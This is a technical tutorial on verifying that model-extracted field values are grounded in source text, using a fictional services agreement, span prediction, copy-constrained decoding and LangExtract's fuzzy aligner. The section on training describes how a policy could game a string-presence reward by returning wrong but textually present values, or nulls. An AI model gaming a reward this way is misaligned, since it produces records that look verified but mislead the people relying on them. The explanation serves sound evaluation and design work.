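# Checking that extracted field values are grounded in the source document

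## What it means for an extracted value to be grounded

Information extraction turns a document written for people into a record that software can store, search and compute with. For example, a hospital might extract diagnoses and dates from letters, or a legal department might extract parties, fees and notice periods from contracts. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) count extraction among the most common uses of language models in deployed systems. The developer supplies a document and a schema, which lists the record's fields and the type of value each may hold. The model then returns a value for every field. A returned value is grounded if the source document, read as a whole, states or implies that value for that field. Most of the difficulty in checking grounding comes from having to consider the whole document and confirm that it supports the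 value for that particular field.

### Valid records with false values

Such records are usually written in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs names with values, as in `"annual_fee": 48000`. JSON Schema is a language for setting rules for a JSON record, such as which names must occur and which values must be numbers or dates. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft standard in progress at the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines a validator as a process that tests whether an input fits a schema. It requires the validator to accept or reject the input based only on the schema and the input itself, without using the source document. A validator that works correctly therefore cannot detect that a fee differs from the one in the source. Grounding checks are separate schemes for verifying values against outside data, which the draft mentions but leaves out of scope.

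Model providers can also enforce the schema while the model writes, using constrained decoding. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a Contextual AI benchmark unrelated to LlamaIndex's benchmark of the same name, describes how this works. The provider compiles the schema into a grammar, which at each step rules out every token, or piece of text, that would break the format. This controls only the format, so the values can still be wrong. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide says the output will follow the schema but "can still contain mistakes". Google's *Structured outputs* tells developers to plan for "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect outputs".

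Singh and colleagues ran 21 models on 5,000 questions about text passages and compared each extracted value with a gold label, the reference answer used to score it. GPT-5.4 satisfied the schema in 99.97% of its responses, but only 82.5% of its values matched the label. The best model on values reached 83.0%. In one meeting transcript the target market is people aged 15 to 35, and a model returned "25 to 35", which has the right type and is a plausible range but has the wrong lower bound. Scoring requires an exact match, so "United States" is marked wrong where the label is "American", and so are correct list items in a different order. Some of the 17% of values that didn't match are therefore correct answers expressed differently.

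*ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring grounding itself, because people compared the values with the page. The team took 100 web extractions by GPT-5-nano, a small model, after discarding every output that failed its schema. Three authors checked each value against the page content and changed 272 of 858 (31.7%). They worked from the model's drafts, which if anything would lead them to leave errors uncorrected. A stronger model may well do better.

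Valid outputs can score low for reasons other than false values. On the sports results in Ferguson and colleagues' benchmark, 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% of fields passed, partly because the scoring penalized whole lists of athletes for structural discrepancies even though most of the individual values were right.

### A services agreement

The following fictional agreement is short enough to keep in mind and contains most of the traps.

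> Northgate Labs Ltd (the "Supplier") and Orrin Foods plc (the "Customer") sign this Agreement on 3 March 2025.
>
> The Customer shall pay an annual fee of £48,000 in twelve equal monthly instalments.
>
> The Supplier does not grant exclusivity.
>
> Clause 7. Either party may terminate this Agreement on ninety (90) days' notice.
>
> Amendment No. 1, 10 January 2026. The parties replace "ninety (90)" in clause 7 with "sixty (60)".

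The schema has eight fields. The agreement gives no start date other than the date of signing, so that date serves as the effective date. The agreement also has no clause on governing law.

| Field | Right answer | Text it rests on | Do its characters occur in the document? |
|---|---|---|---|
| supplier | Northgate Labs Ltd | opening line | yes |
| customer | Orrin Foods plc | opening line | yes |
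| effective_date | 2025-03-03 | "3 March 2025" | no |
| annual_fee | 48000 | "£48,000" | no |
| monthly_fee | 4000 | "£48,000", "twelve equal monthly instalments" | no |
| notice_days | 60 | clause 7 together with Amendment No. 1 | yes, in the amendment |
| exclusivity | false | "does not grant exclusivity" | no |
| governing_law | null | none | nothing to look for |

A validator would pass this record, but it would also pass one that swaps the two companies, dates the agreement 2026-01-10, gives a monthly fee of 48000 and a notice period of 90 days, sets exclusivity to true, and names England and Wales as the governing law. Each wrong value has the right type, and nearly all of them are based on something in the document.

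The last column shows the result of verbatim containment, the test that a string occurs character for character in the source. Four correct values fail it. Two of them, 2025-03-03 and 48000, are normalized values, which restate information from the document in a standard format. The other two are derived values, which have to be computed or inferred because no passage states them. The monthly fee is computed as 48,000 ÷ 12, and false is inferred from a sentence containing "not". The wrong notice period, 90, passes because it occurs in clause 7 and in the amendment that abolishes it.

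### What a checker can ask

Whether a value is grounded depends on several narrower questions, and a check that answers one may provide no information about the others.

1. Is the text there? A program can search the document for the returned string, exactly or with some tolerance for small differences.
2. Where is it? A span is a continuous stretch of source text, given by its start and end positions. A provenance pointer is a reference attached to a value that says where the value came from: a quotation, character offsets, a page, or a box drawn on the page. For 90 there are two candidate spans, and only a pointer shows which of them the model relied on.
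3. Does it concern this field? The date 10 January 2026 is in the document and belongs to the amendment. As an effective date it is a wrong-field value, one that occurs in the source but belongs to another field, role, record or event.
4. Is it affirmed, and is it in force? The word "exclusivity" occurs in a sentence that denies it. Clause 7 affirms ninety days, but the amendment has made that a superseded passage, text that a later or overriding passage has replaced.
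5. Does the conversion follow? From "£48,000" to 48000 is a change of notation, which also drops the currency, so the schema has to fix the unit. From 48000 to 4000 is a division that depends on the instalments being equal and twelve in number.
6. Is a null warranted? Null is the explicit output that the document gives no value for a field. Nobody can point to the span where a governing-law clause is missing, so this question calls for a search of the entire document.

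The value 90 is in the text, has an exact location, and concerns the notice period. It fails only because it is no longer in force. The value 4000 is correct even though it fails the first question on the list, because it is not in the text. Presence in the text is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for grounding, which is a problem because presence is by far the easiest property to test.

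A model can return null for a field only if the schema allows it. OpenAI requires developers to mark every field as required, and the model returns something for each, so a developer who wants null as a possible answer must list it among the permitted types. If `governing_law` admits only strings, the model can't return the correct value, null, and will produce something like "England and Wales". The agreement's "Ltd", "plc" and pound sign make that guess reasonable, but Scottish companies use all three. Null also differs from false. `exclusivity` is false because the agreement denies it; if the agreement were silent, the correct value would be null.

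Ferguson and colleagues use the same distinctions to sort errors. An extracted value counts as a hallucination if the gold label is null, and a missing value counts as an omission if the gold label has one. They separate the two because hallucinations put false information into the system that reads the record, while omissions lose true information. A business may care much more about one kind of error than the other.

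*Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) describes three layers of checks for documents such as invoices: that the syntax is valid, that extracted values occur in the text read from the page, and that the amounts agree arithmetically. In the services agreement, the arithmetic check would compare twelve monthly fees with the annual fee, so it would catch a monthly fee of 48000. It would miss an invented annual fee of 60000 paired with a monthly fee of 5000, which the presence check would reject. But if the presence check were applied to every field, it would also reject the correct monthly fee of 4000, so someone has to decide which checks to apply to each field.

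### Support

The cited text supports a value when, read in context, it makes the value correct for that field. Researchers also call this entailment. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines this relation for sentences. Let s be a sentence that a reader can interpret once they know the time at which it is meant to hold, and let P be a set of passages from some body of text. Then s is attributable to P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s".

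A bare field value is not a sentence, so the definition has to be adapted slightly. Rashkin and colleagues address the same problem in dialogue, where "he was 25 years old" can't be interpreted without the earlier turns, which show that "he" is George Harrison and that the sentence gives his age when an album was released. In a record, the field name supplies that context. `"notice_days": 60` becomes "either party may terminate the agreement on sixty days' notice", and a checker can put "according to" in front of it.

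The value 60 is supported only by clause 7 and the amendment together. Clause 7 alone supports a notice period of ninety days. The amendment alone prints "sixty (60)" without mentioning days or notice, so it doesn't support any notice period. The definition allows for this because P is a set, but a system that attaches only one quotation to each value does not. The right answer also depends on the time t, and in December 2025 it was still 90.

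Derived values fit the definition, but they are less certain. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of three films with running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes, from which a reader may conclude that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The addition is simple, but the conclusion also depends on knowing that these three films make up the trilogy and assuming that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions. Readers differ in how much of this they know or assume, which is why the definition includes a chosen level of confidence. Dividing £48,000 by twelve is safer because the agreement states that there are twelve equal instalments.

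### What the text states and what a model believes it states

When a model returns 60 and cites the amendment, the citation is also model output. *PAGR* (Wang and Wu, 2026), a mathematical framework for retrieving evidence, distinguishes two propositions that are easily confused here. Attestation is the proposition that a span asserts some fact, a claim about the text that anyone can test by rereading the span. Extraction is the proposition that a model believes the span asserts the fact, which is a statistical claim about the model. In this framework, an extractor may propose a fact along with its span, but only an independent check may admit the fact to the store of certified facts. Wang and Wu want system builders to publish how often that check gets attestation wrong.

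Their list of acceptable checks includes verification against the span, a second extractor with a procedure for handling disagreements, human curation, and a test of schema and types. Accepting the schema test seems too lenient. It is independent of the extractor, but it doesn't compare values with the source text. Annotators changed 31.7% of GPT-5-nano's values in output that had already passed such a test.

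There is a trade-off among the others. A string match establishes without a model's judgment that certain characters occur in the text, but it establishes nothing more. A support judge, meaning a model that decides whether cited text supports a value, addresses the more important question, but its answer is only a second model judgment. That judgment is useful to the extent that the judge makes different mistakes from the extractor. If the two are copies of the same model and both read clause 7 but not the amendment, they will probably agree on 90.

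### Grounded and true

A grounded value can be false, because the document itself can be wrong. Suppose the parties agreed on £84,000 but a typist transposed the digits, so the contract shows £48,000. The grounded value is 48000, and an extraction of 84000 would be ungrounded even though it matches the deal. Similarly, null is the correct extraction for the governing-law field because the contract names no governing law, even though a court might well apply English law.

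Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave factual accuracy out of their definition. They treat the source as the reference and leave its quality to be assessed separately. *Attributed Question Answering* (2022) gives a practical reason for this. It is extremely hard to judge whether any but the simplest claim is factual, but a person who can see the source can decide how far to trust it. Wang and Wu prove that their certified facts are true if the sources are correct and the inference rules are valid, and they note that taking a source into a system can't establish that it is correct. Grounding is a more modest property than factual accuracy, but all the evidence needed to check it is in one document.

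### Filtering, review and training

A check can be used as a filter, where the system accepts values that pass and discards, retries or sets aside the rest. Its usefulness then depends on how many wrong values it passes and how many right ones it rejects. If 317 of 1,000 values are wrong, the rate in Brach and colleagues' sample, and the check passes every right value and a tenth of the wrong ones, about 715 values pass. Roughly 32 of those, between 4% and 5%, are wrong, which makes the filter useful for many purposes.

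A check can also guide human review by sending a reviewer to the doubtful fields and showing the cited passage beside each value. The pointer is useful here even when no program can judge support, because the reviewer can read one clause in seconds instead of reading the whole contract. But it also narrows what the reviewer sees, so someone who looks at a highlighted clause 7 next to the value 90 will approve it without checking the rest of the contract.

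The last use of a grounding check is in training. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and the reward is the score each output receives. Training adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A grounding reward rises when outputs pass a grounding check. This reward is attractive because the check needs no gold labels and can run on any document.

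Using the check as a training reward can make the errors it misses more common. A filter doesn't change which mistakes the model makes, so the share that slips through stays at about a tenth. In training, a mistake that passes earns the same reward as a correct answer, and if it is easier to produce, the policy will learn to produce it more often. Suppose the reward is one point for each value whose characters occur in the document. The correct record for the services agreement earns three points, for the two company names and the 60. A record that gives 48 for both fees earns five, because "48" occurs inside "£48,000", and its score is the same whether it gives the notice period as 60 days or 90. If the reward is instead the average over only the fields that have a value, a policy can get full marks by naming the supplier and returning null for everything else. Penalizing nulls removes that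 option but gives the policy more incentive to invent a governing law.

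## Extracting by selecting text: contract clauses and medical guidelines

A model can extract a value by choosing a place in the document, and an ordinary program then copies out the text there. Such a system can't give England and Wales as the governing law of the services agreement, because those words don't appear in it, whereas a model that writes its own answers could. The chosen place also serves as the provenance pointer, without an extra step. This approach is older than current language models, and the older systems are the easiest to follow.

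### Scoring where an answer starts and ends

The standard method is span prediction, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes. The model reads a question together with a passage and computes a vector for each token. One small layer turns the vector of token i into a start score, `s_i`, and another, with its own parameters, turns it into an end score, `e_i`. The span from token i to token j, where i ≤ j, scores `s_i + e_j`. The program returns the span with the highest score.

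Suppose the question asks for the supplier. "Northgate" gets a start score of 5.0 and "Orrin" 4.6, while "Ltd" gets an end score of 4.5 and "plc" 4.8. "Northgate Labs Ltd" then totals 9.5 and "Orrin Foods plc" 9.4, but the span from "Northgate" to "plc" totals 9.8, so the program returns both companies and everything between them. This happens because the model scores the two ends separately. *Learning Recurrent Span Representations for Extractive Question Answering* (2016) had already found that treating the ends as independent reduced accuracy, and its model scores each candidate span as a whole.

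The model also needs a way to answer that the passage contains nothing relevant. *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the language model of that name, represents this answer with a marker token outside the passage. The no-answer score is `s_null = S·C + E·C`, where C is the marker's vector, and S and E are the learned vectors that produce start and end scores. The model returns its best ordinary span only if that span scores above `s_null + τ`. The developers choose the threshold τ using held-out examples. In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017), the model learns a single number that serves the same purpose.

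Suppose the best span for the governing-law field is "Orrin Foods plc", with a score of 3.1, and the no-answer score is 2.8. The difference is 0.3, so the extractor returns the company's name if the threshold τ is 0 and null if τ is 1. A higher threshold therefore produces fewer false values but more omissions.

### Marking clauses in contracts

*CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) applied span prediction to 510 contracts that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Law students, after 70 to 100 hours of training, marked 13,101 clauses in 41 categories, including parties, effective date, governing law and exclusivity. Three more annotators verified each annotation.

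For each category, the model receives a short description of what to look for and a passage from the contract. Some contracts are more than 100 pages long, so a window slides along the text and the model marks a span, or nothing, in each window. More than 99% of the windows contain nothing relevant. Models trained on the raw windows typically learned to mark nothing every time, so the team gave empty windows less weight in training.

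When the best model, DeBERTa-xlarge, was set to find 80% of the relevant clauses, 44.0% of the spans it marked were relevant. For a BERT model from 2018, the figure was 8.2% at the same level of recall. When DeBERTa-xlarge was set to find 90% of the clauses, only 17.8% of what it marked was relevant. These results are dated, and *ContractEval* (2025) has since reused the contracts to test large language models. Still, every irrelevant span was genuine contract text, which shows that selecting text guarantees that a span comes from the document but not that it is relevant.

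CUAD's scoring suits lawyers looking for clauses better than databases that need exact values. A predicted span counts as a match if the words it shares with the annotation make up at least half of all the words in either. Suppose the annotated clause is "Either party may terminate this Agreement on ninety (90) days' notice". A model that marks only "Either party may terminate this Agreement on" shares 7 of 11 words, or 64%, and passes even though it omits the notice period. For party names, Hendrycks and colleagues also accept any prediction that contains the annotated name, so the span from "Northgate" to "plc" would pass too. *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal language tests, leaves out CUAD partly because its party annotations are inconsistent, with some being bare names and others long phrases.

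### Returning line numbers from clinical guidelines

A generative language model has no start and end scores to compare, but it can write down a position. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, found that models are bad at this unless the positions are printed in the input. Llama-3.3-70B scored 27.7 out of 100 when asked for the character positions of names in a text. It scored 70.0 when every word had a position number in front of it, and 82.8 when it instead copied out the text with tags around the names.

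*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers hospital staff's questions using clinical guidelines with numbered lines. A slightly altered dose in an answer could be dangerous. The model first picks one guideline from a list, then follows one of four strategies. The table gives results for GPT-OSS-120B on 96 questions about short hospital guidelines, which average 746 words. Precision is the share of the answer's words that are in the reference answer, recall is the share of the reference answer's words that are in the answer, and F1 combines the two.

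| Strategy | What the model does | Mean length | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | writes out the relevant sentences word for word | 45 words | 79% | 83% | 77% |
| LINES | returns line numbers, and a program prints those lines | 109 words | 54% | 94% | 63% |
| JuniorDoc | drafts an answer from memory, then copies guideline sentences that support or correct it | 118 words | 42% | 87% | 51% |
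| Safety | copies the smallest sufficient set of sentences and labels the role of each | 45 words | 74% | 80% | 72% |

Only LINES makes it impossible for the model to invent text. The other strategies just instruct the model to copy exactly, and the study's metrics don't measure how often it failed to.

Ive and colleagues judge LINES the strongest strategy because omissions can harm patients, so recall matters most. COPY has clearly higher precision and F1. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of line numbers. The LINES prompt tells the model to select the maximum number of relevant lines and to include doubtful ones, while the COPY prompt asks for the minimum. A model would probably return more text under the LINES instruction even if it had to copy the text out. Measuring the effect of line numbers would require running both strategies with the same instruction.

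Three clinicians rated the LINES and Safety answers. They judged 62.5% of the LINES answers "just right" and found no major omissions in them, though 29% contained unnecessary material. They judged 51.0% of the Safety answers "just right" and found a major omission in 16.7%. Four of the 96 LINES answers were irrelevant, although every word in them came from the guideline.

On long documents, LINES selects far more text than the answer needs. The national guidelines in the study average 5,224 words, and their reference answers average 28. GPT-5-mini's LINES answers on these guidelines averaged 441 words, with 94% recall and 15% precision. JuniorDoc reached 92% recall in 193 words. Ive and colleagues suggest that the draft helps because it gives the model something specific to look for.

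A line can also contain more text than a field needs. In the services agreement, the line that answers the supplier question names both companies. That is good enough for a person reading the answer, but the supplier field needs only the span that names the supplier.

### Copy-constrained decoding

A generating model can select a span of any length if a program controls which tokens it may write. Instructing the model to copy exactly is not enough. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to find contract clauses and reproduce them exactly inside a JSON record, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 56% of the time. Common errors among the models they tested were substituting a plausible token in the middle of a span and continuing past its end. Models also tidy up what they copy. In one example from Semin and colleagues, Llama removed the spaces around the hyphen in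 "Saint - Gaudens".

Copy-constrained decoding prevents such changes by tracking every place in the source that the output could have been copied from. Let the source be the tokens `x_1` to `x_n`, and let P be the set of positions from which copying could continue.

1. When a field begins, P contains every position in the source.
2. The model scores every token in its vocabulary. The program sets a token's score to minus infinity unless the token equals `x_p` for some p in P or is the stop signal.
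3. The model picks from what is left. If it picks a token, the program drops every position in P where the source has a different token and moves the rest forward by one.
4. The model and program repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model picks the stop signal.

Each step only extends a string that already occurs in the source, so the finished string must occur there too. Stopping immediately produces an empty string, which can represent null. LogitMatch, the method of Semin and colleagues, applies this constraint to only one field of a JSON record and uses the closing quotation mark as the stop signal.

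Suppose the model is filling in the notice period and writes "ninety". Two positions still match, one in clause 7 and one in the amendment, and both still match after it writes "(90)". The model can then write "days'", which continues only clause 7, write the quotation mark that comes next in the amendment, or stop. If it writes "days'", only one position matches and the program has an exact pointer. If it stops, the value is "ninety (90)" and the program can't determine which passage it came from.

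Semin and colleagues handle repeated strings by having the model add an occurrence number. This raised scores by roughly 30 to 50 points on an artificial task full of repeated phrases, but it relies on the model counting correctly. Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, have the model reproduce the whole document and insert tags around the spans it chooses. At each step the model may write only the next piece of the document or a tag, so the program can always track the model's position in the document. Of 255,312 outputs, 56 failed, all because the model never finished its answer. When the researchers instead asked models to quote some context around each span, 8.5% of the spans were lost because the quotation wasn't in the source. However, tagging took 3.6 times as many tokens as quoting on one set of legal questions, with the models' reasoning switched off.

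The steps above can block a correct value when the model splits it into different tokens than the source does. For example, the source may contain "Orrin" as one token while the model begins with "Orr". A working system therefore tracks positions by character or byte and allows any token that matches the beginning of the remaining text. Štulc and Drchal store the vocabulary in a trie, a tree in which tokens with the same opening bytes share a branch. The program follows the remaining text down the tree and collects every token it passes. This also lets the model stop in the middle of a word or number, so "Northgate Lab" and the "48" in "£48,000" are permitted values.

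JSON formatting can also prevent extracted text from matching the source exactly. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple rule-based mask, and it got no contract clauses right, compared with 14% without a mask. They attribute this to the clauses having to sit inside JSON strings. Matching can fail on a phrase such as `(the "Supplier")` because JSON puts a backslash before each inner quotation mark, and the contract contains no backslashes. The program has to compare the source with the text that the JSON string represents.

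The constraint can also cause errors. Suppose the source gives the effective date as "3 March 2025" at the end of a sentence, and the model starts to write 2025-03-03. The program allows "2025" because it appears in the source, but blocks the hyphen because a full stop comes next there. The model may then stop, leaving only "2025" in the record. *How Optimal is Greedy Decoding for Extractive Question Answering?* (2021) describes an algorithm that computes the probability of every span in the passage and returns the most probable one, instead of choosing one token at a time. It would therefore compare "3 March 2025" with "2025". The algorithm needs only one pass of the model per starting token, because a pass over the text from that token to the end covers every span that starts there.

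Helping the model copy exactly improved accuracy on contracts much less than fine-tuning did. Zhang and colleagues' method, a small trained module that makes the model more or less likely to continue a copy, raised Qwen3-8B from 16% to 35% exact matches. Fine-tuning the model on the task raised it to 96%, and adding the module then made no difference. Training could evidently fix most of the failures on contracts, such as returning the wrong clause or the wrong format. Štulc and Drchal found constrained tagging less accurate on average than quoting context on four of six datasets, because the models marked too many spans or got their boundaries wrong.

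### Fields that accept only verbatim text

Some extraction models let the developer request verbatim text for individual fields. NuMind's *NuExtract3*, a downloadable model that reads text and images, has a field type called `verbatim-string`. The documentation describes it as strictly extractive, except that it reduces runs of spaces or tabs to a single space. An ordinary `string` can hold text the model has deduced, and dates, numbers and true-or-false values have their own types. For the services agreement, a developer would make the two company names verbatim strings and choose other types for most of the other fields.

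The type's name suggests a stronger guarantee than the model provides. The documentation for an earlier version, *NuExtract 2.0 8B*, says the type "instructs the model" to extract text that is present in the input, but doesn't mention a mask on the output. NuMind's evaluation also gives credit for near misses. According to the page for a compressed version, *NuExtract3 W8A8*, the benchmark scores verbatim strings by the number of characters that must be inserted or deleted to reach the right answer. "Orrin Food plc" is one character short, so it would lose very little. A developer who needs the guarantee still has to search the source for the string or add a copying constraint to the model.

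### What selection can return from the agreement

The table shows the best a text-selecting system could do on the services agreement if it were allowed to select more than one span per field.

| Field | Text it can select | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| supplier | "Northgate Labs Ltd" | nothing |
| customer | "Orrin Foods plc" | nothing |
| effective_date | "3 March 2025" | rewrite as 2025-03-03 |
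| annual_fee | "£48,000" | remove the pound sign and comma |
| monthly_fee | "£48,000" and "twelve equal monthly instalments" | divide |
| notice_days | clause 7 and Amendment No. 1 | apply the amendment |
| exclusivity | "does not grant exclusivity" | read the denial as false |
| governing_law | no span | record null |

Because the system selects text from the document, it can never invent a supplier, but it can still return "Orrin Foods plc" as the supplier. That value belongs in a different field, yet it passes every check that the text was copied from the document. The system also can't return 2025-03-03, 4000 or false.

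Finding the notice period requires both clause 7 and the amendment, and a single span covering the two would include everything between them. CUAD's training data handles scattered passages by using a separate example for each annotated span, and the LINES prompt accepts lists and ranges of line numbers. A copy-constrained field can hold a list of strings, with the constraint restarting for each one. But the result is still two pieces of evidence, and a separate step has to combine them to get 60.

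The usual way around these limits is to convert the selected text in a separate step. In CUAD, Hendrycks and colleagues had models extract only the clauses and kept the yes-or-no answers separate, since those can be determined from the clauses. Separating the steps makes sense for dates and amounts. A few lines of code can turn "3 March 2025" into 2025-03-03, and if the record keeps both forms, anyone can check the conversion later.

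The argument is weaker for `exclusivity`, because converting "does not grant exclusivity" to false requires understanding the sentence, which will probably take a model. The model could get it wrong, but it would at least be choosing between two values with the right sentence as input. Conversion does not help with values selected for the wrong field. If "Orrin Foods plc" is wrongly selected as the supplier, there is nothing to convert and the error enters the record.

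Selection is therefore a good choice for names, identifiers and clauses that someone will read in full. For other fields it is a sound way to collect evidence, but the conversion needs its own check. Copy-constrained decoding also has to change the model's token scores at every step, which many hosted models don't allow. Semin and colleagues couldn't run LogitMatch on GPT-5-mini for that reason. Developers who use such models can ask for line numbers, or let the model write its string freely and then search the document for it.

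## LangExtract: matching returned strings to the source text

Like many systems, Google's open-source Python library LangExtract lets the model write its answer freely and searches the document for it afterwards. The launch post from July 2025, *Introducing LangExtract*, links to a demonstration that turns radiology reports into structured records. A developer writes a prompt and a few worked examples. The model then returns a list of extractions, each with a class such as "fee", a text that it should have copied from the source, and optional attributes. In a step called alignment, a part of the library called the aligner searches the source for the span that best matches each returned text.

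Alignment can expose values that the model took from outside the source document. According to LangExtract's documentation on PyPI, models sometimes return content from the prompt's examples. If the model returns "Romeo" from an example when the document is a services agreement, the aligner will find no match in the agreement.

### How the aligner works

Other programmers have rewritten the library in Elixir, following version 1.6.0 of Google's code and one later change. Their guide, *Alignment and Spans*, describes the aligner's steps.

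1. **Tokenize.** The program splits the source and the returned string into tokens. LangExtract's tokenizer treats each run of letters, each run of digits and each run of the same symbol as one token. "£48,000" therefore has four tokens: £, 48, the comma and 000.
2. **Look for an exact match.** The program searches the source for all the returned tokens in an unbroken run, ignoring case. It first places as many extractions as it can together, so that repeated mentions go to successive occurrences, and then tries each remaining one alone. A match gets the status "exact".
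3. **Look for a partial match.** The program takes the longest run that starts with the extraction's first token and also occurs in the source. This is meant for cases where the model joined two separate quotations or added words. The status is "lesser", and the span covers only the part that matched.
4. **Look for a fuzzy match.** The program strips plural endings and finds the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. Coverage is the number of matched tokens divided by the number in the extraction, and must be at least 0.75. Density is the number of matched tokens divided by the number in the source span, and must be at least 1/3. The status is "fuzzy".
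5. **Give up.** The extraction gets the status "not found" and no position.

The density rule rejects matches whose words are too far apart in the source. "Northgate Foods plc" is not a party to the services agreement, but its three tokens appear there in the right order, so its coverage is 100%. They span 13 tokens, giving a density of 3/13, or 0.23, so the fuzzy step would reject the string. With the default settings, however, the partial step runs first and accepts it because "Northgate" matches.

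According to LangExtract's reference page for the aligner, the Elixir version handles each leftover extraction separately, while Google's compares all the leftovers with the source together. The examples below apply the Elixir rules to one string at a time. Google's code may treat the same string differently when it is part of a longer list.

### What happens to strings with no match

The library still returns an extraction it can't find, but with an empty position. The documentation on PyPI gives a line of code that removes these, "to keep only grounded results". That line tests only whether a position exists, so it also keeps partial matches. Suppose the model returns an unsupported value, "The laws of England and Wales", for the governing-law field. The partial step accepts the string because its first token, "the", occurs in the agreement, and assigns it a span containing only that word.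 To exclude such cases, a developer has to filter by status or turn partial matching off.

The aligner doesn't check attributes. The Elixir guide calls them untrusted, and the documentation on PyPI explains that a developer can ask for attributes that draw on the model's general knowledge, such as Juliet's being a Capulet. Yet attributes are the natural place for a converted value. An extraction might have the text "£48,000", which matches the source exactly, and an attribute `amount: 43000`, which is wrong. If the database stores the attribute, the exact match doesn't show that the stored value is correct.

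Putting the converted value in the text field doesn't solve this. The library's documentation recommends verbatim text there, but a contract tutorial by Elastic, a search software company, uses converted values in its examples. If the agreement says "3 March 2025" and the text field contains 2025-03-03, the aligner would find the first token, 2025, and report a partial match on the year. It would report the same partial match for an invented date such as 2025-12-31.

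### Why one threshold doesn't suit every field

Fuzzy matching needs a measure of similarity and a threshold. A common measure is the ratio from Python's standard *difflib* module. The ratio is 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total length of both strings. To count M, *difflib* finds the longest block of characters that the strings share, then repeats the search in the text to the left and right of that block.

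Suppose the model returns a fee of "£43,000" when the fee in the agreement is "£48,000". The matching blocks, "£4" and ",000", contain six of the seven characters in each string, so the ratio is 12/14, or 0.86.

Suppose the model returns the supplier as "Northgate Laboratories Limited" where the source has "Northgate Labs Ltd". The matching blocks are "Northgate Lab", "s L", "t" and "d", which total 18 characters. The strings have 30 and 18 characters, so the ratio is (2 × 18) / (30 + 18), or 0.75.

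A threshold of 0.8 accepts the wrong fee and rejects the right name. Raising it to 0.9 rejects both, and any threshold low enough to accept the name, such as 0.75, also accepts the fee.

Other measures of character similarity have the same problem. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Fuse.js' *How Fuzzy Search Works* (2026) explains that programs usually judge this number relative to the string's length. The edit distance is 1 for the fee and 12 for the name. LeXtract, another Elixir version of the library, uses Jaro similarity, which averages the share of characters matched in each string and the share of matched characters that are in the same order. Its default threshold is 0.85. On the whole strings, the fee scores 0.90 and the name 0.83, so this threshold also accepts the fee, which is wrong,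 and rejects the name.

These measures all count how much text has changed, which is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. Changing one character in a string of n characters usually gives a difflib ratio of (n − 1)/n, so a longer account number can contain more wrong digits and still pass the same threshold.

Google's library once used difflib for its fuzzy step. Version 1.3.0 replaced it with the search for a common sequence of tokens, mainly to align long extractions faster, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *github google/langextract v1.3.0*. Comparing tokens widens the gap between the fee's score and the name's. The fee matches on three of four tokens, exactly the 0.75 threshold, while the name matches on one of three. The table shows how the Elixir rules treat these strings and four others. The ratio compares each string with the nearest passage in the agreement.

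| Returned string | Correct? | difflib ratio | Coverage | Default result | Result with partial matching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £43,000 | no | 0.86 | 3/4 | partial, on "£" | fuzzy |
| Northgate Laboratories Limited | yes | 0.75 | 1/3 | partial, on "Northgate" | not found |
| 48000 | yes | 0.83 | 0/1 | not found | not found |
| 2025-03-03 | yes | 0.36 | 1/5 | partial, on "2025" | not found |
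| does grant exclusivity | no | 0.92 | 3/3 | partial, on "does" | fuzzy |
| The laws of England and Wales | no | no such passage | 2/6 | partial, on "the" | not found |

These are deliberately hard cases. With the default settings, the only string the aligner fails to find is 48000, which is correct. With partial matching off, it finds two strings, and both are wrong.

Raising the coverage threshold to 0.8 would catch "£43,000" on its own but not the same mistake in a longer quotation, because a wrong number lowers the score less as the quotation gets longer. "An annual fee of £43,000" has eight tokens, seven of which match, so its coverage is 0.88.

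### The usual tolerances and what they let in

Exact matching rejects correct strings over trivial differences, so some tolerance is necessary. *Fuzzy Algorithms*, the documentation for iamsystem, a package that matches terms in documents, describes exact matching as generally high in precision but low in recall. Developers therefore add tolerances, often starting with the safest.

| Tolerance | A correct match it allows | A wrong match it allows |
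|---|---|---|
| Case | "NORTHGATE LABS LTD" in a heading | the month "May" matches "either party may terminate" |
| Whitespace | a name split over two lines | neighbouring table cells, 12 and 500, match the number "12 500" |
| Quotation marks | "days' notice" with a straight or a curly apostrophe | 6 feet (6') matches 6 inches (6"), if the rule merges single and double marks |
| Unicode forms | "fi" printed as one joined character, a ligature | "2½" becomes "21⁄2" |
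| Hyphenation | "termi-" and "nation" on successive lines | "re-sign" becomes "resign", and the range "30-60" becomes "3060" |
| OCR confusions | "0rrin Foods", with a zero for the O | £43,000 matches £48,000, if the rule treats 3 and 8 as alike |
| Elisions | a quotation that skips a bracketed remark | "does grant exclusivity" matches "does not grant exclusivity" |
| Edit distance | a name with one letter missing | an amount with one digit wrong |
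| Token overlap | a surname placed before the first name | "Customer pays Supplier" matches "Supplier pays Customer", if the rule ignores order |

LangExtract ignores case and the spaces between tokens even in its exact step, so an "exact" match may not be verbatim. The guide advises developers who need verbatim text to compare the span with the source again. The tokenizer doesn't normalize the text in any other way. If a PDF stores the "fi" in "notification" as a ligature, the whole word counts as a mismatch, although the fuzzy step may still accept a longer quotation that contains it.

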